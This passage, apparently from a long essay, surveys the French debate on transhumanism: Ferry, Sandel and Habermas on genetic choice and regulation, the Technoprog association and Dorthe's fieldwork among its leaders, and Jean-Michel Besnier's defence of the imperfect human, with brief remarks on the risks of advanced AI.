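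Sandel, a philosopher at Harvard, asks people to accept what they have not made, which Travier summarises in *Transhumanisme et éthique* as an attitude of humility and gratitude. Ferry sees nothing to be grateful for in a blind and unjust genetic lottery. He says that a child's inherited disease is a "bug" in nature, not the parents' fault or a punishment from God. He therefore wants the welfare state to fight natural inequality as well as social inequality.

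But Sandel argues in *The Case Against Perfection* that parents who can choose their children's traits become responsible for them. If a couple could have prevented the disease and did not, neighbours or insurers may blame them, and Ferry's reassurance that they had nothing to do with it would no longer be true. Vaccination already gives parents this kind of responsibility, and few would give up vaccines to avoid it, so Sandel's point does not rule out preventing disease. His argument is more troubling for traits such as intelligence, which parents could always have improved further.

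Habermas raises the hardest objection to Ferry's case. Travier presents their disagreement as a dispute over whether choosing a child's traits reduces or increases the child's freedom. In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas imagines a young person who learns that her parents selected her genes for some purpose. She can dispute and eventually reject the way they raised her, but she cannot do the same with her genes. He thinks she may no longer feel that she is the sole author of her life. He makes an exception for preventing severe disease, because one can safely assume that the child would have agreed.

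On Ferry's principles, the girl in Habermas's example loses no choice that she would otherwise have had, because no child chooses its genes and chance decides them if the parents do nothing. If the change protects her from illness, she will be able to do more with her life. Ferry describes this as a move "from chance to choice", and from heteronomy (being ruled from outside) to autonomy. He compares it to the way marriages for love replaced marriages imposed by parents or villages.

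The comparison supports Habermas. In a love match, the couple make a decision that they will live with, whereas an embryo's parents choose for someone else, which is closer to an arranged marriage. Ferry has shown that human beings as a group would have more control over what happens to them, but not that the child would have more control.

Only a narrower claim survives, about benefits that are useful in almost any life. A girl is unlikely to resent a healthy heart, whatever she decides to do. If her parents had chosen genes for great height because they wanted a basketball player, she might well resent it, and Ferry has no principle with which to answer her. Habermas's objection does not apply to an adult who takes a drug to slow her own ageing, which is the kind of enhancement Ferry cares about most. Ferry and Habermas agree on inherited disease. Ferry says that doctors must replace a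 single faulty gene if they can.

Habermas needs a workable line between disease and ordinary variation, and Ferry reports a transhumanist example that challenges that distinction. Two men are 1.45 metres tall, one because of a childhood illness and the other because his parents are very short. They suffer equally, so transhumanists ask why only one should be treated. The example is persuasive about suffering, but treating everyone who is short would not solve the problem, because someone would still be the shortest.

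Ferry also faces the charge of eugenics, and he concedes that the word fits in one sense. He calls his version the exact opposite of the old eugenics because it repairs the weak instead of eliminating them. That is true of gene editing, but prenatal testing and embryo selection, which were much more common when he wrote, do not repair anyone.

### Regulation and the tea strainer

The 2016 book has a second subject, the platform economy of Uber, Airbnb and the car-sharing firm BlaBlaCar. According to the review *L'éternité et après* in Le Quotidien du Médecin, Ferry links this economy to transhumanism through an English-speaking tradition in which people should do whatever they can and the state should not interfere. Ferry rejects that view. He defends free markets as the only system that creates wealth, but he expects the state to uphold the common good against private interests, and he distrusts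 companies too powerful for any government to control. He writes that regulation has never been a more decisive issue.

Ferry is just as hostile to prohibition. He calls the precautionary principle "ce fichu principe" (that wretched principle) and contrasts it with reasonable rules that accept well-understood risks instead of seeking safety at any price. Dorthe considers this reading short-sighted at best, and the French constitution supports Dorthe. It applies the principle to grave and irreversible environmental damage, and calls for the authorities to assess the risks and take provisional, proportionate measures, which is quite close to what Ferry says he wants.

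Ferry gives two reasons why new technologies escape ordinary democratic control. They develop exponentially, so legislators are always late. They are also very hard to understand and even harder to control, partly because the science exceeds what politicians and the public know, and partly because the companies and lobbies behind them are enormous. International competition adds to the difficulty.

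Dorthe finds a tension between Ferry's claim that regulation is urgent and his comparison of a ban on Uber's cars to stopping the river Amazon with a tea strainer, a pun on the American retailer. Ferry also calls UberPop the first ripple of a tsunami, Alexandre's favourite image. The only detailed proposals Dorthe could find in the book concern the labour market: unemployment benefit that falls over time, more flexible employment and an end to the 35-hour week. Dorthe concludes that Ferry's technological determinism leads him to admit that politics is powerless.

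That conclusion is a little too strong. Dorthe's evidence includes Ferry's remark that, in theory at least, nothing is now impossible, but something can be possible without being inevitable. Ferry can also consistently think that bans fail and rules work. But his two reasons count against rules as much as bans. If officials are too slow and ignorant to forbid a technique, they are unlikely to manage to permit it under detailed conditions, because those conditions take more expertise to write than a ban.

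Ferry's own example shows he was too pessimistic. UberPop let people without a professional licence carry passengers for money. Uber suspended it in France in July 2015, and the Constitutional Council upheld the ban that September, months before Ferry's book came out. Licensed drivers kept working through Uber's app. The state had banned one version of the service and regulated another, the middle course Ferry recommends.

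Medicine is easier to regulate than Ferry suggests. Members of parliament do not understand pharmacology either, so they leave drug approval to specialised agencies. Speed is also less of a problem than in software, because a company must test a treatment for ageing on patients for years before selling it. The most serious difficulty he raises is the size of the interests involved, since a rich company can lobby an agency or move its research abroad.

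Ferry does not offer a rule that an agency could apply. He asks whether a technique makes people more human, which gives little guidance to an official who must decide on, say, an embryo edited for a better memory. By 2023 his distinction had become even less useful to regulators. He believes most of the posthuman projects he condemns are impossible, so nobody needs to ban them, and he welcomes most of the projects he thinks possible.

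Some rules do follow from Ferry's principles. His emphasis on autonomy suggests allowing adults more freedom to alter themselves than to alter their children. His concern with natural inequality suggests public funding, because he warned in 2016 that unequal access to the new medicine could become unbearable. He is too confident that the existing welfare state would prevent this. He says he knows of no doctor who treats patients differently according to their wealth, but INSEE, the French statistics office, has found that the richest 5% of French men live about thirteen years longer than the poorest 5%.

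### From Alexandre to artificial intelligence

Ferry admired Alexandre's *La Mort de la mort* "despite its transhumanist fervour". Dorthe found that Ferry adopted Alexandre's picture of a powerful American movement and quoted at length his claim that comfortable modern life has weakened natural selection. Both men fear European decline. But Alexandre recommends enhancement mainly because other countries will adopt it, whereas Ferry asks whether it would be good even if nobody else did, so he has to defend it on moral grounds.

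Ferry and Alexandre have moved further apart on artificial intelligence. In the interview *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, Alexandre expects AI to surpass nearly all human beings in 2027. He describes it as an intelligent species and wants to forbid it to improve itself without supervision. The subtitle of Ferry's *IA* (2025) is a question about whether to expect a "great replacement" or complementarity. According to the publisher's description, reproduced by the book site Margins, most researchers in the field expect a machine to surpass people in every domain within a decade. The description lists conscious machines, immortality and regulation among the book's questions, and presents the task as organising cooperation between people and AI.

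Ferry's objection to posthumanism was that no machine would ever be conscious, but the forecast singularity could happen even if he is right. A machine does not have to feel anything to outperform a radiologist or design its own successor.

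## Technoprog and socially minded transhumanism

Alexandre rejects the label "transhumanist", and Ferry refuses to say whether he is for or against the movement. The members of the Association française transhumaniste called themselves transhumanists, but they had to keep explaining that they were not Californian libertarians.

### From a mailing list to an association

Before the association, France had a transhumanist group called Les Mutants, a few anonymous writers who published manifestos online from 2001. They hoped to see infrared light, debate with robots and live on the Moon, and they proposed shrinking the world's population through sterilisation and "antinatal" allowances. Dorthe estimates that their mailing list had about 200 subscribers, of whom perhaps ten were active. The group withdrew in 2007. In his lecture on the movement and its aims, *Entre le désir d'améliorer l'homme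 et la peur de le perdre* (2017), Marc Roux calls the group radical but marginal.

Accounts of when the association began differ because it formed in stages. Some of its future founders opened a public mailing list on 6 November 2007. By early 2009 they had decided to become an association under the law of 1901, the usual legal form for French clubs and charities. They declared it to the authorities on 8 February 2010 and announced its launch that March. Insee's *Situation au répertoire Sirene* (2025) also gives the February date.

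The founders registered the association as "Association française transhumaniste : Technoprog !". "Technoprog" is short for "technoprogressive", a position that the American sociologist James Hughes developed in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). Roux sums it up as left-wing transhumanism. He cites internal surveys of the World Transhumanist Association, which then had about 2,000 members, in which more than 40 per cent called themselves technoprogressive and about 20 per cent libertarian. If those figures are right, French critics who described transhumanists as libertarians were describing a rich and famous minority.

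Roux has been president since the beginning. He did doctoral studies in history and taught in higher education for ten years, according to IRCAM's *Marc Roux*. He ran the association from a Greek island. Didier Cœurnelle, its long-serving vice-president, is a Belgian lawyer and Green politician. IEET's *Affiliates* also lists him as co-chair of Heales, a society for longer healthy life, which meets monthly in a Brussels bar called À la mort subite ("Sudden Death"). The artist Olivier Goulet, who made jackets from a synthetic material resembling human skin, sat on the board for years. Several founders left and insisted that their names no longer appear, because they feared for their academic careers.

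Dorthe was member number 10 when he joined in 2010. The association had about 20 members in 2013 and just over 100 in 2017. Roux called this growth "exponential" in the same lecture in which he dismissed the word as a slogan when used by believers in the singularity. A hundred members paying the full fee of 30 euros would bring in 3,000 euros a year, less than L'Obs estimated Alexandre could charge for one lecture. The leaders discussed private sponsorship several times but always put it off because they feared a sponsor would damage their image or take over their message.

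### A transhumanism of the left

Roux and Cœurnelle published *Technoprog* in 2016, with a subtitle that Roux translates as "transhumanism at the service of social progress". Cœurnelle summed up the programme in one sentence, saying he wanted a much longer, healthy life that would also be peaceful, happy and respectful of the environment, thanks to science and not in spite of it. *Écologisme et transhumanisme*, by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group hostile to the movement, quotes that sentence in order to attack it.

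In his 2017 lecture, Roux argues that longer healthy lives would reduce inequality. People now go from school to training to a job to retirement, which gives them roughly one chance at a good position in society. Someone who stayed healthy for much longer could alternate between training and work, and start again from nothing several times. But a longer life also gives fortunes more time to grow. At 3 per cent a year, savings left untouched for an extra fifty years more than quadruple. Longer lives would make people more equal only if governments also changed how they tax wealth.

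Like Ferry, Roux wants to correct natural inequalities. He says that physical and cognitive differences at birth are an important cause of social inequality, and that reducing them would complement other efforts to fight it. He also accepts the most common objection to enhancement, that it would divide humanity into groups moving at different speeds. He says any new technology in an unequal society is likely to serve the powerful first.

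He replies that this is true of technology in general. But enhancement could be worse than most technologies in this respect, because people who bought a better memory could use it to earn the money for the next improvement. Public funding is the obvious remedy, but Roux does not say who would pay. One member started a petition for a national plan for "metabolic medicine" and an online page, with 17 followers in 2018, calling for investment in longevity.

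On safety, the association is closer to the critics of enhancement than to Alexandre or Ferry. Roux accepts the precautionary principle, which Alexandre called a delirium, as long as it is "reasonably applied", and he wants manufacturers to test new products far more before selling them. In 2017 the members revised the association's statutes to include the prevention of health, environmental and social risks.

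Roux's boldest proposal is moral enhancement. He says many transhumanists put their greatest hope in improving how people are disposed to behave. He argues that the human brain has not changed in 200,000 years and that its aggression, possessiveness and limited empathy suited the Palaeolithic. Neuroscience might let people adjust these tendencies in themselves. Otherwise, he suggests, every revolution may just repeat the same story. He presents this as a hypothesis to test, and history gives some reason to doubt it, since most societies abolished slavery without any change in the human brain. The association also wants enhancement to be voluntary, but people with the least empathy may be the least likely to choose to increase it.

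Roux admits that it is mostly the heads of the large technology companies who make "real" transhumanism. He names Kurzweil at Google and Peter Thiel, an investor in Facebook and a supporter of Donald Trump, and says they are not progressives. He responds by separating transhumanism from politics. Transhumanists ask whether human beings have a fixed essence or are always becoming something else, he argues, and people of the left and the right can give the same answer. This shows that a left-wing transhumanist is not contradicting himself, but it does not help the left-wing version prevail over that of the technology companies, which have the laboratories.

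In 2014 the association asked other transhumanists what they proposed to do about inequality. It made the social question the theme of that year's TransVision conference in Paris, the first since 2010. Participants drew up a Technoprogressive Declaration, which activists in Britain later used as a basis for a political party.

The organisers feared a disruption, so they checked the bookings carefully and kept watch at the door. Three people came to hand out leaflets. Another opponent got in unnoticed and wrote Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Trois jours chez les transhumanistes*, a mocking account of the event. Its targets include the artist Yann Minh, who told the audience that a man with a hammer was already a transhumanist process. By that definition, people have been transhumanists since the Stone Age, and the term is too broad to describe a distinct movement.

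### A philosopher on the board's mailing list

Gabriel Dorthe, a philosopher at the University of Lausanne, had started his doctorate a few months before the association registered. He subscribed to its public mailing list in March 2010. When he tried to read the minutes of a board meeting, Roux told him that joining was the quickest way to get access, so he joined. In 2011 Roux invited him onto the board's own list, after which he received nearly all the working documents and could attend the monthly online meetings, which began at 8:30 p.m. and often ran past midnight. By March 2018 he had sent 606 messages to the board's lists. Roux suggested several times that he stand for election, but he always declined.

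This gave Dorthe evidence he could not have got from interviews and manifestos. He saw how the leaders chose their words, what they worried about and how long they argued over details. He was also open with them about his purpose. In 2011, when he brought two of them to a hearing at the think tank Terra Nova, its rapporteur said he supposed Dorthe had not told them the truth about its intentions, but Dorthe had already warned them to expect criticism.

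The drawback is that he helped to shape the group he was studying. In 2012 the philosopher Isabelle Stengers warned him that a group so eager for critical debate might give him a dominant position in it. Goulet told him that the others listened closely to him, and the opponent who slipped into TransVision described him as "the dominant philosopher". Nobody can say how the board would have behaved without him. He also worked mostly online and never managed to attend the meetings in Paris bars where new members were recruited. His findings are therefore stronger for the dozen or so people who ran the association than for its other members.

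Dorthe had expected engineers and hackers but found people with interests close to his own, in philosophy and public debate. He describes them as a public for other people's technological promises. They follow announcements for clues to the future and speak up for devices that do not exist yet, which he calls "absent objects". Members cared about an existing prosthesis mainly as a sign of a better one to come. The title of his thesis, *Malédiction des objets absents*, refers to the curse he thinks these absent objects have put on the whole debate.

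The association moved its online forum from one platform to another, lost the passwords, and closed it in 2017 because hardly anyone used it. Such ordinary trouble with technology makes the members much less frightening than some of their critics supposed, but it also limits how much their optimism counts as evidence. They read the same announcements as everyone else and had no special knowledge of what the laboratories could do.

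Alexandre put dates on his predictions and spoke of a tsunami, but Dorthe found that the activists agreed great changes were coming and were unsure when. Critics often accused transhumanists of wanting to be all-powerful, which Dorthe thinks is nearly the opposite of the truth. The members felt that society urgently had to prepare for inventions that laboratories and start-ups were developing out of its reach, but they had very little success getting politicians to listen.

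Technoprog's members worked hard to look respectable. They debated at length whether to keep using the word "transhumanism", which they called the "T-word". They favoured an academic tone and tried to separate solid science from hopes and ideology, usually portraying their opponents as irrationally afraid. Besnier, already one of their fiercest critics in France, helped them hold their first public conference at the Sorbonne in January 2011 and spoke at it. In spring 2017 they chose a slogan through a long procedure, from which Dorthe concludes that they cared more about what to preserve of human beings than about replacing them.

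Dorthe's fieldwork also contradicts Roux on the environment. Roux says that the association has put environmental questions, along with health and social ones, back at the centre of transhumanism, but Dorthe found that transhumanists rarely took a position on the environment. When he asked them about it, they mentioned good food, recycling and renewable energy, which people can support without transhumanism. Dorthe's account is more convincing because he had read their messages for years.

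The French debate mostly ignored these people and blamed the GAFA, the French shorthand for Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. Dorthe objects that this made politics look powerless from the outset, even as the same speakers called on politicians to prevent a disaster. Those who wanted a discussion often overlooked the activists too. In February 2018 the magazine Usbek & Rica opened an online group to create a space for debating transhumanism, as if none existed, and it soon had 1,776 members. Three students at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, founded a think tank on the subject but seemed uneasy about working with activists, although transhumanists had been asking for such a debate for decades.

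The critics had a reason to ignore the association, and Roux's own remark about "real" transhumanism supports it. To find out whether enhancement is coming, it makes more sense to study Google than a group with a hundred members. But many critics also made claims about what transhumanists want and why, and Dorthe is right that they should have asked some transhumanists.

### An embarrassing ally and a staged trial

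Alexandre gave transhumanism more publicity in a few weeks than the association had in years. He also spoke at one of its conferences. Dorthe found that journalists and think tanks sought out Alexandre and Ferry for a message that was more radical and more depressing than the activists' own. By comparison, Roux's favourite slogan, "another transhumanism is possible", sounded like harmless idealism.

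Roux counts Alexandre among the convinced transhumanists who avoid the word for tactical reasons. Roux calls "the death of death", the title of Alexandre's first book, a slogan that works well on the media, but he thinks it is bad philosophy. He argues that if a mind depends on a finite piece of matter, whether a brain or a machine, something outside that matter could always destroy it. No one could therefore be certain of living for ever, and a materialist can hope for a very long life but not for immortality.

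Alexandre and the association came together again on 22 June 2017, when lawyers and magistrates held a mock trial of transhumanism at the Palais de Justice in Paris. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Le « Procès du transhumanisme »* describes the evening in detail and with open contempt. A law firm that advises digital businesses organised the trial, with help from the public prosecutor's office, the national school for magistrates and a legal publisher. The chief prosecutor at the Paris Court of Appeal presided.

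The case was set in 2039. Under a government that favoured transhumanism, police officers and "vigilant citizens" had received electronic corneas that recorded what the wearers saw and linked them to the Ministry of the Interior. Five young opponents of enhancement had hacked the network with a virus that blinded some of the wearers. Alexandre testified for the victims, using his usual argument about foreign competition. Ganascia testified for the accused, arguing that such an implant mutilates people rather than enhancing them, and that hacking it was a way to warn the public. The prosecution asked for up to twelve years' imprisonment by neural interface. The judges recommended consulting a bioethics commission, supervising experiments with irreversible enhancement and writing a "cybercode".

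The audience also voted, and sided with the victims. Three days later, the association announced in the title of an article that the public was "unanimously favourable to transhumanists".

The vote does not support that title. The audience had to decide whether people who blind others by hacking their implants have done wrong, and someone who wanted to forbid all enhancement could still answer yes. Pièces et main d'œuvre made the same argument, and the group's hostility does not weaken it, because anyone can check it against the scenario. The audience also did not represent the French public. Its members had chosen to come, many of them already favoured enhancement, and the publicity carried the logo of the international transhumanist organisation Humanity+. Finding out what the French thought would have required asking a random sample whether they would accept such an implant, or let others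 have one.

The case was also a strange one for this association to celebrate. Emmanuel Daoud, one of the defence lawyers, attacked the electronic cornea because the ministry controlled it and because the rich would keep such devices for themselves. Technoprogressives also worry about unequal access, and they want individuals rather than ministries to decide what happens to their bodies.

### The singularity and artificial intelligence

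Many transhumanists believe in the singularity, but Roux does not. Speaking for the French technoprogressives, he calls it a kind of spiritual doctrine about the end of time. He says that its historical foundations have no substance and that its supporters repeat Moore's law like a mantra. He is almost as sceptical about copying minds onto computers. A conscious machine does not seem impossible to him in the long run, but he thinks a mind copied into one might be a new person rather than a continuation of the original. The association also does not support cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope that future doctors will revive them.

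Roux nevertheless takes the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence seriously. He is proud that a transhumanist, Bostrom, supplied the arguments behind the warnings that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates gave in 2015. This concern is compatible with doubting Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, because a machine could become dangerous even if the law is false, and Bostrom's argument does not depend on it.

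After ChatGPT appeared, a contributor wrote *Transhumanism and AI toward prosperity or extinction* for the association's website. The article sorts transhumanists into five camps. The first sees little danger in AI, and the second sees a great risk but one worth taking. The third would accept the replacement of humanity by machines as part of the natural order, the fourth wants technology to advance as fast as possible, and the fifth wants to slow or stop the most advanced systems. The article argues that human extinction would make every other transhumanist hope pointless, and cites AI safety researchers' average estimate of a 30 per cent chance that AI will cause it. Those researchers chose to work on the problem, and a much larger survey of AI researchers in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent.

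The article rejects Alexandre's plan to raise human intelligence so that people can compete with machines for jobs. It argues that people would lose, because an AI system does not sleep, can copy itself instantly, and by the author's estimate thinks about fifty times faster than a person. The author also thinks people should not try to compete. When tractors arrived, society reorganised itself so that people no longer had to spend fourteen hours a day in the fields; it did not fit farm workers with giant wheels. The author suggests responding to AI in the same way.

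The analogy is effective against Alexandre's argument, but it is too optimistic. Most people who left the land lived on wages from other work. If machines take over work in general, people will need another source of income, and the article does not discuss what that would be. Alexandre did address that question when he rejected a universal basic income, though his answer was harsh.

Instead of enhancement as a defence, the author wants AI that shares human values. This is hard to reconcile with Roux's view that people still carry the aggression and possessiveness of the Palaeolithic, because a machine that learned its values from human behaviour would learn those traits too. It would have to learn from what people approve of on reflection, but people disagree about that.

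## Jean-Michel Besnier's defence of the imperfect human

Jean-Michel Besnier helped Technoprog hold its first public conference, but he thinks transhumanists want the wrong thing, whether or not enhancement works. He researched how computing and the cognitive sciences affect people's idea of themselves. He asks why anyone would want to stop being human, and answers that people have grown tired of it.

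In *Demain les posthumains*, Besnier considers whether humans will give way to creatures of their own making, part machine and part organism. Tavangarrizi (2011) reconstructs his argument in *Analyse de la problématique des arguments moraux entre le transhumanisme et l'humanisme*, a master's thesis that quotes the book at length. People resent the body, he argues, because it falls ill, ages and dies. But desire needs a body, so anyone who shed theirs to live forever would also lose the desire to live forever. Besnier suspects that the wish to shed the body comes from exhaustion, because a society that offers endless choices and demands constant performance makes people unbearable to themselves, and they want relief. He borrows from Jacques Ellul, a French critic of technology, the idea that people envy machines their power much as they envy animals their untroubled lack of self-awareness.

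Besnier is much less attached to a fixed human nature than Fukuyama, with whom Tavangarrizi groups him. When Habermas expressed horror at living alongside clones, Besnier saw a failure to widen the circle of beings with whom people can communicate. He wanted to know how people might live in an enlarged humanity that included animals and robots, and he wrote that Renaissance humanism had become unworkable.

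### Promethean shame

Besnier's diagnosis owes most to the German philosopher Günther Anders, who in 1956 described "Promethean shame", the embarrassment, rather than pride, that he thought people felt about their own inventions. The name refers to Prometheus, who in Greek myth stole fire from the gods and gave it to human beings. In 1942 Anders had visited an exhibition of machines in California with a friend, who lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back, as if ashamed to bring such clumsy tools near such precise ones. Anders concluded that the friend was ashamed of having been born instead of being designed for a purpose and manufactured, as machines are.

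In *L'avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l'humain*, a lecture at the Institut Diderot, Besnier (2023) discusses a second complaint that Anders identified, the "malaise of singularity". When a light bulb burns out, an identical one can replace it, but a person is unique and so dies for good. Anders told of a dying man who asked whether doctors could preserve him like tinned fruit, or find him a spare. Besnier thinks transhumanists who hope to copy their minds onto silicon want much the same thing.

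In *L'offensive transhumaniste contre la naissance* (2019), Besnier argues that birth offends transhumanists because nobody chooses it. Cloning, artificial wombs and made-to-order babies would replace an accident with a decision. He counters with the philosopher Hans Jonas's image of the newborn child, whose fragility moves adults to protect it and who could still become anything. Besnier holds that vulnerability opens people to communication, empathy and desire.

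That is a good reason to care for vulnerable people but a poor reason to keep them vulnerable. Doctors are kind to the sick and still try to cure them. Someone who lived to 150 in good health could still lose a child or die in an accident. Besnier's defence of human limits is therefore stronger against immortality than against the longer lives that Ferry and Technoprog want.

The diagnosis of weariness is also hard to confirm. Besnier supports it with the work of Alain Ehrenberg, a sociologist who argued in 1998 that depression had replaced guilt as the typical complaint of the age. But Ehrenberg attributed this to the pressure to show initiative and choose one's own life, which has little to do with shame before machines. Besnier has better evidence from a transhumanist meeting he attended in Paris, where a woman objected that people are not robots, because they are conscious. An American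 speaker threw up his arms, said "alas!" and explained that consciousness had become a hindrance. The diagnosis fits that speaker but not the Technoprog members whom Dorthe studied.

Besnier also recalls Alexandre telling someone who did not want to be immortal that this proved they were depressed. Besnier reasonably asks what one can do with such an argument, but his own is uncomfortably similar, since he explains transhumanists' views by their weariness of being human. Even if he were right about all of them, a safe drug against ageing might still be worth taking.

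### The star key

*L'Homme simplifié* (2012) is about the machines people already live with. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Humain trop inhumain* describes the book's opening scene, in which a caller listens to Vivaldi for a quarter of an hour before an automated voice orders him to say certain words or press the star key. The caller has to adapt to the machine because it cannot adapt to him. Besnier sees the same thing in office software and biometric scanners. He objects to simplification, which removes part of what a person could have said, but not to simplicity. His examples include text messages without syntax and the use of "friend" for both real and virtual friends. In his account, technology and language together lifted people out of the animal condition, but technology is now emptying language of its depth.

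In *Individu et platitude*, an essay on individualism, Besnier argues that communication tools encourage people to see themselves as transmitters and receivers of information, who care less about what a message means than how widely it spreads. Internet enthusiasts compare each user to a neuron in a planetary brain, but a brain can lose a neuron without noticeable effect. Besnier quotes the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who wrote that immorality begins when people say that someone else could take their place. People who believe they matter no more than one ant in an anthill can use this humility as an excuse to feel responsible for nothing.

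One example in the essay counts against Besnier's argument. A Swiss computer company staffed by people with Asperger's syndrome labels every cupboard, bans telephones from its offices and asks visitors to use email. Besnier warns readers not to take these employees as a model for a future humanity that docilely accepts binary choices. But the arrangements allow people who find hints and telephone calls difficult to hold a job, so the technology seems to have widened their lives.

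More generally, a loss of meaning is hard to measure. Besnier gives little evidence that the habits machines teach spread to the rest of life, and a caller who has just pressed the star key may talk to his wife exactly as before. Where researchers can test such claims, the results do not always favour him. French psychologists followed nineteen twelve-year-olds through their first year of texting and reported in 2014 that it had not harmed their spelling, although the sample was small and spelling does not measure the loss of meaning that concerns Besnier.

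Besnier would say that the demand for figures is part of what he objects to. He follows Aristotle in taking ethics to be about the conditions for living well, alone and together, a wider question than the benefits and drawbacks of an invention. He is right that a loss can be real even if nobody has measured it. Nobody needs a survey to see that a caller cannot explain a problem that isn't on the phone menu. But when Besnier says that whole societies have sunk into depression, he is making an empirical claim and should give evidence for it.

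### Unfinished by nature

Besnier told Alexandre that he knew only one indisputable definition of the human, Rousseau's, in which man is a perfectible being. He explained that human infants, unlike animals, are born unfinished and have to make something of themselves. Anders similarly thought that human beings were poor in instincts and badly fitted to the world, and therefore freer than animals, according to a review of his writings in La Vie des idées (2024).

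Ferry used Rousseau's idea of perfectibility to defend longer lives, so the idea alone cannot settle the dispute. Besnier reaches a different conclusion because he thinks human improvement has no final state. In his view, people can always improve, but a being that had escaped birth, suffering and death would no longer be part of that process. He therefore denies that transhumanists are heirs of the Enlightenment, whose thinkers hoped for progress that continued from the past, whereas believers in the singularity hope for a break with it.

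Besnier's argument is persuasive about Kurzweil, but less so about the slower route in Bostrom's FAQ, where a person becomes posthuman through many small modifications. Each step could look like ordinary progress, and Besnier's principle doesn't indicate where to stop.

Besnier takes his view of who should decide from Plato's *Protagoras*. In the myth Protagoras tells, the animals have received all the natural advantages and people have none, so Prometheus steals fire and technical skill for people. These are not enough, because people wrong one another whenever they gather in cities, and they are close to dying out when Zeus sends Hermes with the art of politics. Besnier takes this art to be the language people use to argue, deliberate and decide what to do with their techniques. Without it, he says, competition and selfishness would have made their society unlivable.

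Plato's text differs slightly from this account. People in the myth can already speak, but they are destroying one another when Hermes arrives with justice and a sense of respect or shame. Another detail supports Besnier better than the one he uses. Hermes asks whether to give these gifts to a few specialists, as with medicine, where one doctor serves many people, and Zeus tells him to give them to everyone. On that reading, engineers and investors should not decide the direction of technology alone.

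Besnier cites the case of Kevin Warwick, a British cyberneticist who has experimented with implanted chips, as an example of technology being turned against language. According to Besnier, Warwick regards language as a permanent source of lies and disagreement and would like to replace it with direct communication between brains.

### The first exchange with Alexandre

Besnier debated these ideas with Alexandre in their 2016 dialogue. In the prologue, they say they agree that rational and respectful argument is valuable, and that technology is neither good nor bad in itself because everything depends on how people use it. The second agreement is odd for both of them. Besnier had written a book about machines that narrow what people can say, whatever their owners intend, and Alexandre thinks people have very little choice about what is coming.

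Alexandre opens by asking why anyone should go without a treatment for blindness. Besnier agrees at once that nobody should, but asks whether people must therefore accept everything they are able to do. He quotes a maxim he attributes to Dennis Gabor, the physicist who invented holography, that whatever is technically feasible deserves to be done, regardless of the ethical consequences. He says politicians and industrialists treat innovation as a dogma, to be pursued no matter what. Alexandre replies that he supports the culture of innovation and that "we will go further because we can". This is nearly the maxim Besnier has just attacked, and it doesn't answer his question about whether people should go further.

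Alexandre is more convincing when he says that the line between repair and enhancement will disappear, citing the artificial retina and the vaccine. Besnier does not answer these examples. He instead offers Rousseau's definition of humans by their perfectibility, which Alexandre calls outdated because biotechnology can improve animals too. Alexandre cites three experiments that, he says, made mice more intelligent with human DNA or human brain cells. The latest, from 2015, had given mice larger brains, but the researchers had not yet tested whether the mice were any cleverer. Alexandre also misses Rousseau's point. Perfectibility is a capacity to improve oneself, and a mouse altered by a biologist has not done that. The same is true of a child whose parents chose its genes, which is a good argument that Besnier could have made but did not.

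Besnier says that improving the species, which has an older name, eugenics, has become an obsession. He is careful not to sound like a traditionalist. "We are moderns," he tells Alexandre, adding that moderns naturally like technology, and he dismisses the Amish ideal as folklore.

Alexandre accepts the word and returns to the prenatal selection he regrets. He asks how any politician will stop parents from preferring gifted children when the law already allows abortion for an intellectual disability. Besnier again changes the subject, comparing Kurzweil with the French biologist Jean Rostand, who in 1962 looked forward to the transformation of man. Rostand wanted everyone to share the benefits of research, Besnier writes, whereas Kurzweil is an almost aggressive individualist. So Besnier does not object to every kind of eugenics and judges it partly by its purpose. In the 2019 text he also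 says he would certainly not oppose assisted reproduction or recommend births without ultrasound, although both techniques make selection possible. This leaves Alexandre's question unanswered, because a couple choosing between embryos can produce the result he fears without sharing any of Kurzweil's ambitions.

After retelling the myth from the *Protagoras*, Besnier says that nobody could class him with the obtuse technophobes and that his position should offer a way out of the confrontation between bioconservatives and technoprogressives. He also complains that people now use figures to silence argument. Alexandre insists that the confrontation is real and cites a poll in which only 13 per cent of the French approved of raising children's IQ by intervening on the fetus, against 38 per cent of Indians and 39 per cent of Chinese. The poll may well show that the French are reluctant, but there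 are more than two positions, since someone can welcome a retinal implant and refuse to alter a fetus, as Besnier does.

Besnier and Alexandre disagree most about IQ. When Alexandre warns about international competition, Besnier replies that this worship of IQ belongs to another age and that measuring people by it reduces them to animals or machines. He may be right that IQ captures only a narrow part of intelligence, but a narrow ability can still make a country rich or well armed. He needed to show that the advantage would be small or that it was worth giving up. Alexandre never explains why a population with higher scores would live better, which Besnier had wanted to know from the start.

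### Glasses, vaccines and sharks

Besnier eventually answered the objection he had passed over when a doctor at the 2023 lecture said that, with his glasses, artificial hip, implants and stents, he already felt like an enhanced man. Besnier replied that the doctor was a repaired man. Glasses and artificial hips restore an ability that humans normally have, whereas enhancement adds a new one, as when a drug lets soldiers go without sleep for days, or when someone acquires a shark's sensitivity to electric fields or a bat's echolocation through transferred genes. He hesitated over the pacemaker, which works on its own inside the body, but decided that it only maintains a mechanism that is already there.

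The same test applies to Alexandre's example of the vaccinated person. A vaccine prepares the immune system to do what it can already do, and surviving measles gives much the same protection as being vaccinated against it. So the most common objection to Besnier is weaker than it looks.

But the test also allows things he rejects. A child whose parents selected the embryo for high intelligence would be well within the human range and have no faculty that other people lack, so by the standard of the species the child would not be enhanced. The test would therefore rule out the shark's sense, which hardly anybody is asking for, while allowing the selection that Alexandre expects millions of parents to make. Besnier would have to rely on his broader question of whether people would live better, and by that measure a new sense might do less harm than a competition over children's IQ.

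Besnier is also somewhat uneasy with the word "repair". In 2019 he refused to apply it to human beings and preferred "care", because one repairs a machine. In 2023 he noted that doctors increasingly speak of repairing patients, and he suspected that some would use a deficiency as an opportunity to impose an enhancement. He said that the enhanced man comes out of the repaired one. This concedes a good deal to Alexandre, who had predicted that repair would lead to enhancement.

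### Why false prophecies matter

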